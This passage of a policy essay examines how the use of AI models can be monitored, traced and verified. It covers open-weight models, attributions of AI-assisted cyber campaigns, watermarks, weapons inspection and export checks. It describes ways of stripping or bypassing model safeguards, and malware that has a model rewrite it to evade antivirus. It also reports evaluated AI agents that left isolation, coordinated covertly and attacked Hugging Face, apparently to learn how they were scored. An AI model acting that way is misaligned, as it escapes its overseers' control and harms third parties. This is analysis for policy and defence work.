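The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight. A company executive who hears about part of an operation has not seen the intelligence behind it and does not answer to voters. Commanders also need to know their tools will work. Katsas accepted this reasoning when he wrote that balancing the risks is a matter for the President and the Secretary of War.

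Amodei conceded publicly that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he argued that the developer knows how its model fails. Anthropic presented its limit on autonomous weapons as similar to a crane's load rating, which a manufacturer can set without claiming authority over the building site. The comparison works less well for surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it also objected because it thought the law was out of date, a political judgement that a better model would not change.

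The Pentagon's argument is stronger against a supplier that wants to approve operations as they happen than against a limit both sides agreed to in advance, because a commander can plan around a known restriction or use a different product. According to the California court, Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, and the Pentagon had not identified them as a security risk before negotiations broke down.

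Someone other than the supplier could check whether the limits are followed. The Pentagon's inspector general and the congressional committees that oversee the military and intelligence agencies have cleared staff, and they can ask for orders and briefings that no AI company would see. They could start with Claude Gov's risk scores and compare a sample of high-scoring requests with what the unit did next, which is evidence a classifier lacks. OpenAI's published contract terms don't provide for such a review.

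## What can be seen when a model runs on the user's own machines?

When someone downloads an open model and runs it on their own computer, their requests never leave the machine, so no provider can log them or check them with a classifier. There is also no account to suspend, and the developer can't recall the copies people have made. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that an organisation running a model this way must do its own logging and enforce its own rules. That may suit a careful bank, but an offender can choose not to log anything.

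The only control that comes with the weights is the model's training to refuse certain requests. Users can weaken or remove these refusals by training their copy a little further on examples in which it complies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, estimates that stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a recent model from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai), costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

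Users often don't need to retrain a model to get past its safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience with another Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got round this by asking again a few times.

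### From the server room to the drone

A developer that installs a closed model on a customer's premises cannot see the requests but still knows who the customer is. Its contract can require usage totals for billing or allow an auditor to visit, and the developer can withhold the next version from a customer that breaks the terms. Without an auditor's visit, the developer knows as little about how the model is used as Microsoft did about the software on the Israeli military's own servers.

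Secrecy rules can keep an auditor away from a disconnected government system even if the contract gives the auditor the right to visit. The government's own overseers can still ask for its records, but a foreign government can't.

A model on a drone or another weapon may leave no record that anyone can read later. The device has little storage, and a drone that explodes on its target destroys whatever it stored. If the drone sent video back by radio, the operator may have the footage, but perhaps no record of why the model chose one lorry over another.

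When anyone can freely download a model's weights, the developer usually doesn't know who is using them. It also can't deny a particular user the next version if it publishes those weights too.

### What traces remain

Outsiders can still learn something from the things people do around a model.

| Trace | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Download counts | Roughly how popular a model is | Who runs it, since one download can supply a thousand machines and automated software may fetch the same file every day |
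| Rented computing | Who rented which chips, where and for how long | Which model ran, and why |
| Purchases of chips | How much computing the buyer could do | Whether the buyer runs AI on them, and for what |
| Procurement notices | Which model an agency wanted, and its stated purpose | Whether the agency got it or used it |
| Papers and patents | What researchers say they built | Whether anyone put it into service |
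| Leaks | Actual use, sometimes in detail | Whether the leaked case is typical |
| Captured equipment | Which chip a device carried, and perhaps which model | What the devices nobody captured were doing |

Even lawful use is hard to trace. The two House committees spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models and requested documents from firms including Airbnb and DoorDash. They still concluded that much of the use was hard to track, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. The committees want restrictions on Chinese models, so they had reason to stress the danger, but the same difficulty applies to an American or French model.

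Captured equipment gives the most direct evidence about weapons. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published a list of the components in the V2U, a Russian attack drone. They included an Nvidia Jetson module, a small computer for running AI models. The module showed that the drone could run a vision model on board, but not how many of these drones had picked a target without a person's approval.

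### Military work with open models

The best-known breach of an open model's licence became public because the researchers published their work. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the military's Academy of Military Sciences, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta, whose policy forbade military use, could do little more than call the work unauthorised. Its licence requires a user to delete the model once Meta ends the agreement, but Meta couldn't find the copies or check that anyone had deleted them. The researchers' paper didn't establish whether the military ever used ChatBIT.

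Chinese developers have since released much stronger open models, so a Chinese military laboratory needs Llama less. In October 2025 Reuters reported that the state arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's model to carry out support tasks autonomously. Reuters based its account of China's military AI on research papers, patents and procurement records.

Procurement records are also the main evidence for 2026. In a notice from 10 July, China's military sought DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" in a military cyber range, a training ground for computer attacks. In an earlier notice, from October 2024, it sought Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network, where staff could adapt them. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which summarises the House report, says that the notices describe what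 the military wanted to buy and that the committees found no live operation using DeepSeek.

Some of this work may not break any licence, since DeepSeek's V4 comes with the MIT License, which allows military use. But MiniMax's licence for M2.7 forbids any military purpose, and *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that the Chinese military has also explored running MiniMax's models on isolated internal networks. Whether the military broke the licence would depend on which version it tried and whether MiniMax had agreed. If MiniMax hadn't agreed, it would have had no technical way to notice the use.

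A closed model's abilities can also move out of its developer's sight when someone uses its answers to train another model. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems. The two companies might have noticed someone collecting answers in bulk, but they could not see what the new systems did afterwards.

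Papers are useful evidence of what a laboratory can do, but the researchers decide what to publish. An army that has seen the foreign press coverage of ChatBIT has good reason to keep its next project secret.

### How far behind are open models?

The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. If the gap were years, a provider's monitoring of its best closed models would cover most of the dangerous uses. The research group Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January, on an index that combines many tests. In the same month CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch AI averaged over the best open models, while CAISI assessed a single model on different tests.

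AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that Moonshot's open model matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks. Moonshot released the weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5. The gap has therefore stayed about the same, while the hacking ability of models that anyone can download has risen a good deal.

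Open-weights models may perform about as well as closed ones on some general tests. In October, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro had scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

### The hardware

The main obstacle to running a strong open model is memory. A common form of compression stores each parameter in four bits, or half a byte, so a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes. GLM-5.2, released in June, has 744 billion parameters (Sivesind 2026, *Alert*) and would need about 372 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them can hold the model and the working memory it needs while answering. K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters and would need three such servers, or 24 chips.

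Most hobbyists could not get that much hardware, but an army, a company or a well-funded criminal group easily could. It is also far below the roughly 760 H100s at which the American rule on renting out chips abroad applies, and even further below the scale of Baker and colleagues' proposals.

The hardware requirement is also falling. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as GLM-5.2, yet CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cyber work when it came out. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, though it warned that the real lag may be longer because developers often tune small models for benchmarks. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that a single 32-gigabyte gaming card will run a model as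 good as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. Osman is an enthusiast for local AI, and his forecast would require a large gain in efficiency, because such a card has less than a tenth of the memory that GLM-5.2 needs today.

### Cyber operations and biology

For cyber operations, a lag of about five months gives defenders that long to fix weaknesses before attackers have a similar model that no provider is monitoring. Cost is unlikely to stop the attackers. AISI ran models through a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got as far as Opus 4.5, and $1.19 with the weaker V4 Pro. The simulated network had no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model would succeed against a well-defended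 network.

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool driven by a DeepSeek model. An attacker can run such a model privately or reach it through DeepSeek's API, and DeepSeek would have a log only if the attacker used the API. Either way, investigators would start from what the attacker left on the victims' networks.

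No comparable public figure exists for the gap in biology. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions biological capabilities alongside cyber ones, but AISI warns that its cyber results can't be used to draw conclusions about other fields. A few months' notice would in any case be less useful in biology, because a software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days, while a new vaccine takes months or years to develop and distribute.

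A person with a question about a pathogen needs very little computing to get an answer from an open model, perhaps a few minutes on a rented server. Running the model this way avoids the classifiers that guard against novices. It also removes the developer's chance to catch specialists later. Anthropic caught specialists this way after its classifiers had let most of their work through.

### Looking inside a weapon

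When a model runs inside a weapon, another state could in principle check it by examining the weapon. The 2025 Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates how well states could verify various agreements. They judge that rules for computing in data centres are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort. They expect the same five years to raise verifiability for AI-enabled weapons only from "very limited" to "limited".

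They blame both technical limits and politics. To prove that a drone obeys a rule, a state would have to reveal how the drone works, and an enemy could use that knowledge to jam or deceive it. Weapons also move around, so an inspector who has examined one drone can't easily say what is flying a few days later.

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contains the most detailed proposals for getting round this. Mittelsteadt accepts that no army will open all of a weapon's software to foreigners, and suggests inspecting only the part relevant to the rule being checked. Suppose the rule is that a human must decide when a drone fires. The army can keep the camera, navigation and operating system closed, in what Mittelsteadt calls quarantine zones, and inspectors assume that all of these contain AI. The firing mechanism is a verification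 zone, which inspectors may examine to trace where its commands come from. The drone fails if a command to fire can arrive from a closed part, and passes if commands can come only from a human operator through other open parts.

Inspectors could also look for AI chips and see what they are connected to. This would miss a small model running on an ordinary processor.

Keeping the drone compliant after the inspectors leave is harder. Mittelsteadt proposes recording a hash of the inspected code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. A later inspector computes the hash again and compares it with the recorded one. Legitimate updates also change the hash, so each one would need a new check. He also suggests attaching a sensor that picks up the faint electromagnetic radiation a processor gives off as it runs. Unusual radiation could mean that someone has changed the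 software.

Mittelsteadt presents all of this as a starting point for engineers, but more engineering might not solve two problems. Tracing a command back to the operator's console doesn't establish that a person made the decision, because software could be operating the console. The other problem is speed. Mittelsteadt quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who thought verification should catch a violation early enough for the other side to respond. Building forbidden missiles takes months or years, but an army could keep compliant software on its drones throughout peacetime and load a different version on the first day of a war.

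### The case for open weights

Many users run models on their own machines mainly because the provider can't monitor them there. A hospital can have a model summarise patient records without sending them to another company, and a lawyer can do the same with a client's papers. Monitoring is only as trustworthy as whoever does it, and in some countries the provider is a danger to users. Providers in China, for example, have to report forbidden political speech, so a dissident there is much safer with an open-weight model on a laptop.

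A second strong argument for open models is independence. Anthropic's customers had no say when it shut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. When users download a model, nobody else can switch off their copy or quietly change how it behaves. AISI lists this dependability among the benefits of open models, along with lower cost and the freedom to adapt them. A country that runs its schools or courts on open models doesn't depend on a few American firms for continued access.

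Open weights also let outsiders study a model directly instead of relying on its developer's account. AISI's researchers need access to weights for some of their safety work. Security teams can use open models to review confidential code. Even Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

These are good reasons to want open models, but scrutiny helps less with monitoring than it might seem. Researchers who examine the weights can learn what a model is able to do, but not what anyone is doing with it. The privacy that protects users also worries investigators, since no rule can keep a dissident's laptop private while exposing the laptop of someone designing a pathogen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that anyone who wants to monitor every use of a model should keep its weights in a closely watched data centre,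 which would rule out open release. A compromise would have to be about which abilities developers release, and when.

### Testing, filtering and delay

Testing before release is the least controversial remedy. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026 and held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, and Anthropic's researchers published theirs on 29 September. By then anyone could have a copy, so the weak safeguards they found could no longer be fixed. Testing helps only if the developer is willing to withhold the model when the results are bad, and two weeks may be too short for outsiders to finish their tests.

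A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that users have less to unlock. Moonshot did this with hacking material for K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the earlier K3 33.3%. Leaving the material out removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The reduction was probably this small because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

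Filtering may work better for biology, where more of the danger lies in specific facts. In 2025 researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and AISI removed text about dangerous biology before training some small models. The models stayed poor at the subject even after substantial retraining on it. But they could still use the information if someone supplied it with the question, as a specialist could do from journal articles.

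Staged access gives defenders a head start. Zhipu let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 first, while OpenAI and Anthropic permanently restrict their most capable hacking models to registered organisations. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before other developers caught up with the model. A developer of open models could give defenders a similar period of early access and publish the weights later, though users would have to wait for the privacy and independence they want.

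But one developer's patience achieves little if another publishes an equally strong model. Much depends on China, which now produces the strongest open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government hasn't decided how to balance openness against control. Xi Jinping called for both in a speech in July.

Defences outside the model can prevent harm whichever model an attacker uses, even if nobody learns which one it was. Banks can repair their software faster and watch their networks for intruders, and companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Ansari similarly finds, in the case of enforcement, that retraining a model removes the controls inside it but that controls outside it can survive. Such defences offer much less protection against military targeting, because a software update can't protect the people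 under attack and the army doesn't need outside approval for a strike.

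## Can an attack be traced to a model and an operator?

When an attack gets past those defences, investigators usually start with a damaged network and no usage log. They have to work out whether the attacker used AI, which model it was, and who directed the operation. Answering one of these questions may not help with the others. For example, police can identify a hacker from a bank transfer without learning which model helped, if one did. A script can also look like a chatbot's work but contain no clue to who asked for it.

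A provider that detects an attack carried out through its own service knows which account and model were used, but it may know little about the person behind the account or what happened on the victims' networks.

| Evidence | Was AI used? | Which model? | Who directed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's account records | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, through payments, addresses and the requests themselves |
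| Access key or model name inside malware | Very probably | Usually | Only if the key leads to the attacker's own account |
| Traffic from a victim's machine to a model's API | Probably | The service, and sometimes the model | No |
| The attacker's servers, tools and choice of targets | Rarely | Rarely | Often the best evidence |
| Style of the code or text | Often a good guess | A weaker guess | No |
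| Watermark | Yes, if enough of it survives | The provider that holds the secret key | No |

Attackers can falsify much of the evidence used to trace them. One activist hacker ran a campaign for a month on stolen access keys, using software that mixed the campaign's requests with those of the keys' real owners. Attackers also hide their network addresses by sending traffic through other people's connections. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how APT27, a group linked to China, used Gemini to speed up work on software that probably manages a network for relaying traffic this way. The software supported mobile routers, which would make an attacker look like an ordinary household customer.

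Attackers sometimes expose their own systems by mistake. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) reports that an Iranian state group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and its encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the group's campaign.

Investigators used to treat an attacker's skill as a sign that a state was involved. Anthropic argues that skill is no longer such a sign, because individuals using AI now run campaigns that until recently needed many specialists.

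### The campaign Anthropic blamed on China

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it labelled GTG-1002, using Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

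Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. It based this partly on speed, since Claude received thousands of requests at peak and carried out several operations a second. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

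This is good evidence that Claude worked largely unattended, but weaker evidence for any particular percentage. Anthropic doesn't define a unit of work. Measured by time, the human share in the example is between 1% and 14%. That range leaves out the time people spent building the software that ran the operation. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called building that software the hardest part. He also thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without the AI. Anthropic's total would also leave out anything the operators did with other tools.

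According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic's published report does not set out the evidence, but Klein described some of it to CyberScoop. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the probable goals of China's Ministry of State Security. He also said the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose.

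The overlap in infrastructure is potentially the strongest of these clues, because a reused server can connect two operations directly. Outsiders couldn't check it, since Anthropic shared the technical indicators (such as server addresses) only with selected partners. The working hours are weaker evidence, because several other countries share China's time zone and anyone who wanted to frame China could copy its office hours and holidays. Such clues will also become rarer as agents need fewer human approvals and can work through the night.

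The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators and nothing that defenders could act on. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited the company for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that outside researchers were much more measured than Anthropic about the discovery's significance.

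Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, doubted that the behaviour fitted ordinary espionage. She pointed out that Chinese state hackers have models of their own, and questioned why they would use an American service that was likely to catch them. She suspected that they wanted the US government to notice. But they may simply have used Claude because it was better at the job.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* describes the group as having a "likely China nexus". This is more cautious than "state-sponsored", because it could also cover a contractor or a criminal with looser ties to the government.

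### GTG-20006 and Russian intelligence

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes another espionage group, GTG-20006, whose victims left evidence that a second company could examine. Anthropic identified more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies and defence companies. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

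Anthropic says the group used AI at every stage, but gives no percentage for AI's share of the work. Claude built tools, sent phishing emails, ran commands on victims' systems and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. If a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote and retested it until the product no longer detected it. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

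Anthropic is fairly careful about naming a state. One operator was a Russian speaker who used the handle "JackPoterz", and the group's methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. Anthropic also says its attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

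Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) describes the same method of attack from the victims' side. The hackers gained control of Wi-Fi networks in hotels and similar venues, then sent guests to fake sign-in pages or fake software updates. Microsoft connected the hackers to Midnight Blizzard because they tricked people into authorising access in a similar way, extracted email by the same route and chose similar victims.

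Similar methods can point to more than one suspect. Microsoft attributed the attack to Midnight Blizzard, although it saw a resemblance to an earlier operation by Forest Blizzard, its name for APT28, which Western governments place in Russian military intelligence. Readers can be fairly confident that the attacker was Russian, but less sure which service was responsible.

In this case, Microsoft published web domains, server addresses and file hashes that defenders could search for, and Anthropic also included indicators in its report. A hotel can use these indicators to find out whether the group attacked it, but they don't establish who employs the hackers. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) uses the looser description "Russian-aligned".

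The two companies' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, and Anthropic cites public reporting to support its own conclusion. But each company had evidence the other couldn't see. Microsoft could infer only that AI might have been used to write one piece of malware, based on the detailed comments in its code, while Anthropic had the group's requests to Claude.

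### Malware that calls a model

Some malware contains a prompt and an access key for a hosted model. Once on a victim's computer, it sends the prompt to the model and runs whatever code comes back. Ordinary malware carries its commands inside it, where security software can look for them.

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported that government bodies had received emails that seemed to come from a ministry official. The attachment installed a program that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG and Google calls PROMPTSTEAL. The program prompted Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write Windows commands for collecting information about the computer and copying its documents. It sent these prompts through the API of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. Google Threat Intelligence Group called this the first malware it had seen querying a language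 model in live operations.

The malware's code identified the exact model but not the operator. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) linked the attack to APT28 with "moderate confidence". Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) noted that the Ukrainian authorities had not explained why. Google later named APT28 without that qualification. Hugging Face's logs might not have helped much, because the malware probably used stolen access tokens and sent its requests from the victims' computers. The logs would then show the tokens' owners and the victims' IP addresses.

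*AI-powered malware is here* (Axios, 2025) reports that Google found another such program, PROMPTFLUX, by searching files uploaded to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal for code that called Gemini. One version prompted Gemini every hour to rewrite the program's entire source code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. The program was still experimental and couldn't yet break into anything. Google had the code, the model and the access key, and it disabled the accounts and other assets involved. It did not link the program to a particular group, though the file names suggested that whoever was behind it wanted money.

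Disabling a key may also stop working. The operators of PROMPTSPY, a later program for Android phones, can send it new Gemini keys remotely.

Searching for access keys can turn up malware nobody has reported. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes a search through a year of VirusTotal files that found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different keys. An access key doesn't make a program malicious, so the researchers also looked for suspicious prompts. They found MalTerminal, which prompts GPT-4 for ransomware code. MalTerminal calls an address that OpenAI has since retired, so it probably dates from before November 2023, according to eSecurity Planet's *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory*.

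Requests to an AI model may stand out on a victim's network. Splunk's *Analytics Story* describes traffic to Hugging Face's API as abnormal for most businesses, though it would be routine at a company that develops AI. Traffic that resembles requests to a model can also mislead investigators. Akamai found malware that contacted a web address ending like a standard chatbot API, but the requests didn't have the right format, and the address belonged to the attackers' own control server.

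### Style and fingerprints

If investigators have no key or account, they can examine the code or text. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had planned a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw in a web administration tool. Google had high confidence that AI had helped to find and exploit the flaw. Their script had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. Google didn't believe the model was Gemini, but didn't identify which model it was.

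Automatic detectors do well on long, unedited prose. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans et al., 2024) reports a detector that caught over 90% of ChatGPT's text while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human writing. Editing can make detection much less reliable. In *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text* (Krishna et al., 2023), rewording the text with another model cut the share that the detector DetectGPT caught from 70.3% to 4.6%, with false alarms held at 1%.

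Identifying the particular model is harder, although some test scores are high. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written a passage, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Much of the pattern that distinguished the chatbots remained after another model rewrote or translated the text. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports 95.4% accuracy in identifying which of five models had written a C program.

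In a real investigation, the possible models aren't limited to five. If the attacker used another model, a classifier trained this way will still pick one of the five. New versions appear every few months, and each may write differently. An attacker can also use one model for the first draft and another for the corrections.

Investigators can identify a model more accurately if they can question it, for instance after finding the attacker's server still running. The LLMmap method (2024) identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight questions. It needs a live model, so it can't be used on a script that an attacker left behind.

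### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider deliberately adds to a model's output. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into "green" and "red" ones, with a new division at every step. The model then slightly favours green. If half of all tokens are green, ordinary text of T tokens should contain about T/2 of them. A detector counts the green tokens, g, and calculates

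z = (g − T/2) / (√T / 2)

A high z means the text has more green tokens than chance would explain. Suppose the watermark raises the green share to 70%, and an editor who replaces a token has a 50% chance of choosing a green one.

| Text | Expected green tokens | Chance of that many in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 140 | Less than 1 in 50 million |
| 200 tokens, half of them replaced | 120 | About 1 in 350 |
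| 800 tokens, half of them replaced | 480 | Less than 1 in 50 million |
| A 40-token command, unedited | 28 | About 1 in 120 |

A detector can still find a watermark in edited text if the text is long enough. In a follow-up study the same year, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the watermark was not completely removed even when people thoroughly rewrote the text. The detector needed 800 tokens on average to find it, at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. But the commands that LAMEHUG requested were single lines. Code is also harder to watermark than prose, because a program often stops working if the model picks a different token.

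A watermark of this kind identifies only the provider. To find the customer, the provider could search its stored answers for the suspicious text. Krishna and colleagues tested this on a collection of 15 million answers and found 80–97% of the answers that had been reworded, while wrongly matching 1% of human writing. That error rate is far too high to accuse anyone based on a match, but an investigator could use matches to choose which accounts to examine. The search works only while the provider still has the answers, which it may keep for 30 days.

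### The same attack with a local model

An attacker who runs an open model leaves no records with a provider, and can also omit the watermark because the attacker controls the program that picks each token.

PromptLock, an academic demonstration of AI-driven ransomware, sends its prompts to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss:20b through an interface common on privately run systems, according to SonicWall. Investigators who captured the program could read the prompts and the model's name. An attacker could hide both by running the model on a private server and sending only finished commands to the victim.

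If GTG-1002 had worked this way, Anthropic would have had no request rates to estimate AI's share of the work from, and no record of the operators' hours. The group mostly used open-source security tools that human hackers also use, so each victim might have seen an ordinary break-in, and perhaps nobody would have connected the 30 targets. Investigators would have had to rely on older kinds of evidence, such as reused servers, payments and informants. If police seized the attacker's computer, a hash of the model file could identify an unmodified model exactly.

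### When nobody ordered the attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. METR could learn this much because the agents were running in OpenAI's own tests, where investigators could study their actions and reasoning. A victim who saw only the incoming traffic might have suspected a large criminal gang.

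The attack was traced to a model and a company, but not to a person who had chosen the target. In such a case, investigators have to ask who set the agents' task, who was supposed to contain them and whether anyone ignored a warning. California's lawsuit against OpenAI takes this approach, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

### Banning, prosecuting and accusing a state

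A provider can ban an account on suspicion, so Anthropic didn't need to know the operators' names or nationality to ban GTG-1002's accounts. It banned the accounts as it found them, during the ten days it spent working out the scale of the operation.

Prosecutors need much more evidence, because in the United States and Britain they must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person committed the crime. A provider's log can connect a request to an account, but police would still have to connect the account to a suspect's devices, movements or money. Prosecutors would also have to satisfy the court that the log is genuine. The handle "JackPoterz" would be a useful lead, but far from enough for a conviction. Prosecutors may not need to identify the model, though, since breaking into a computer is a crime with or without AI.

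To accuse a state, investigators also have to connect the hackers to its government. Under the international law of state responsibility, a private group's attack generally counts as the state's own if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, but not merely because they share enemies. In 2007 the International Court of Justice said that charges of exceptional gravity against a state need "fully conclusive" evidence.

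Governments rarely take such accusations to court. They decide for themselves how sure they need to be, and often withhold evidence to protect their sources. A mistake could lead to sanctions or retaliation against the wrong country. Claims of responsibility don't settle who carried out an attack either. DomainTools' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* assesses attacks on supermarket refrigeration in October and November 2026. In it, the competing attributions range from the hacker groups NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest to a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which France has formally blamed.

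A company that calls a group "state-sponsored" doesn't have to meet any of these standards, but readers may take the label as a formal accusation. Identifying the model does little to support the label. If the attributions are right, Chinese state hackers used an American model, and Russian state hackers used both an American and a Chinese model.

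## What do export-control checks show about following a product after sale?

Governments have followed sensitive goods after sale for decades. The United States restricts exports of many products with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, lasers and AI chips, and sends officials abroad to see where some of them ended up, in visits called end-use checks. An end-use check starts with a known buyer who has promised to use the product in a certain way, whereas investigators of a cyberattack have to work backwards from the damage.

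### From licence to visit

Suppose a medical-imaging company in Kazakhstan wants to buy eight servers containing 64 advanced AI chips. The seller asks the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, for an export licence and names the buyer and the intended use. The buyer may also have to sign an end-use statement, in which it says what it will do with the servers and promises not to pass them on. The bureau can refuse the licence or attach conditions.

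If the bureau has doubts, an officer can visit the company before the bureau decides. In this pre-licence check, the officer finds out whether the company exists and could plausibly use 64 chips. After delivery, an officer may carry out a post-shipment verification by finding the servers and checking whether the company is using them as it promised.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) explains the three ratings the officer can recommend. A check is favourable if the buyer is following the rules and unfavourable if there are signs of a breach, such as missing servers. It is unverified if the officer couldn't complete it, for example because the company refused entry or couldn't be found.

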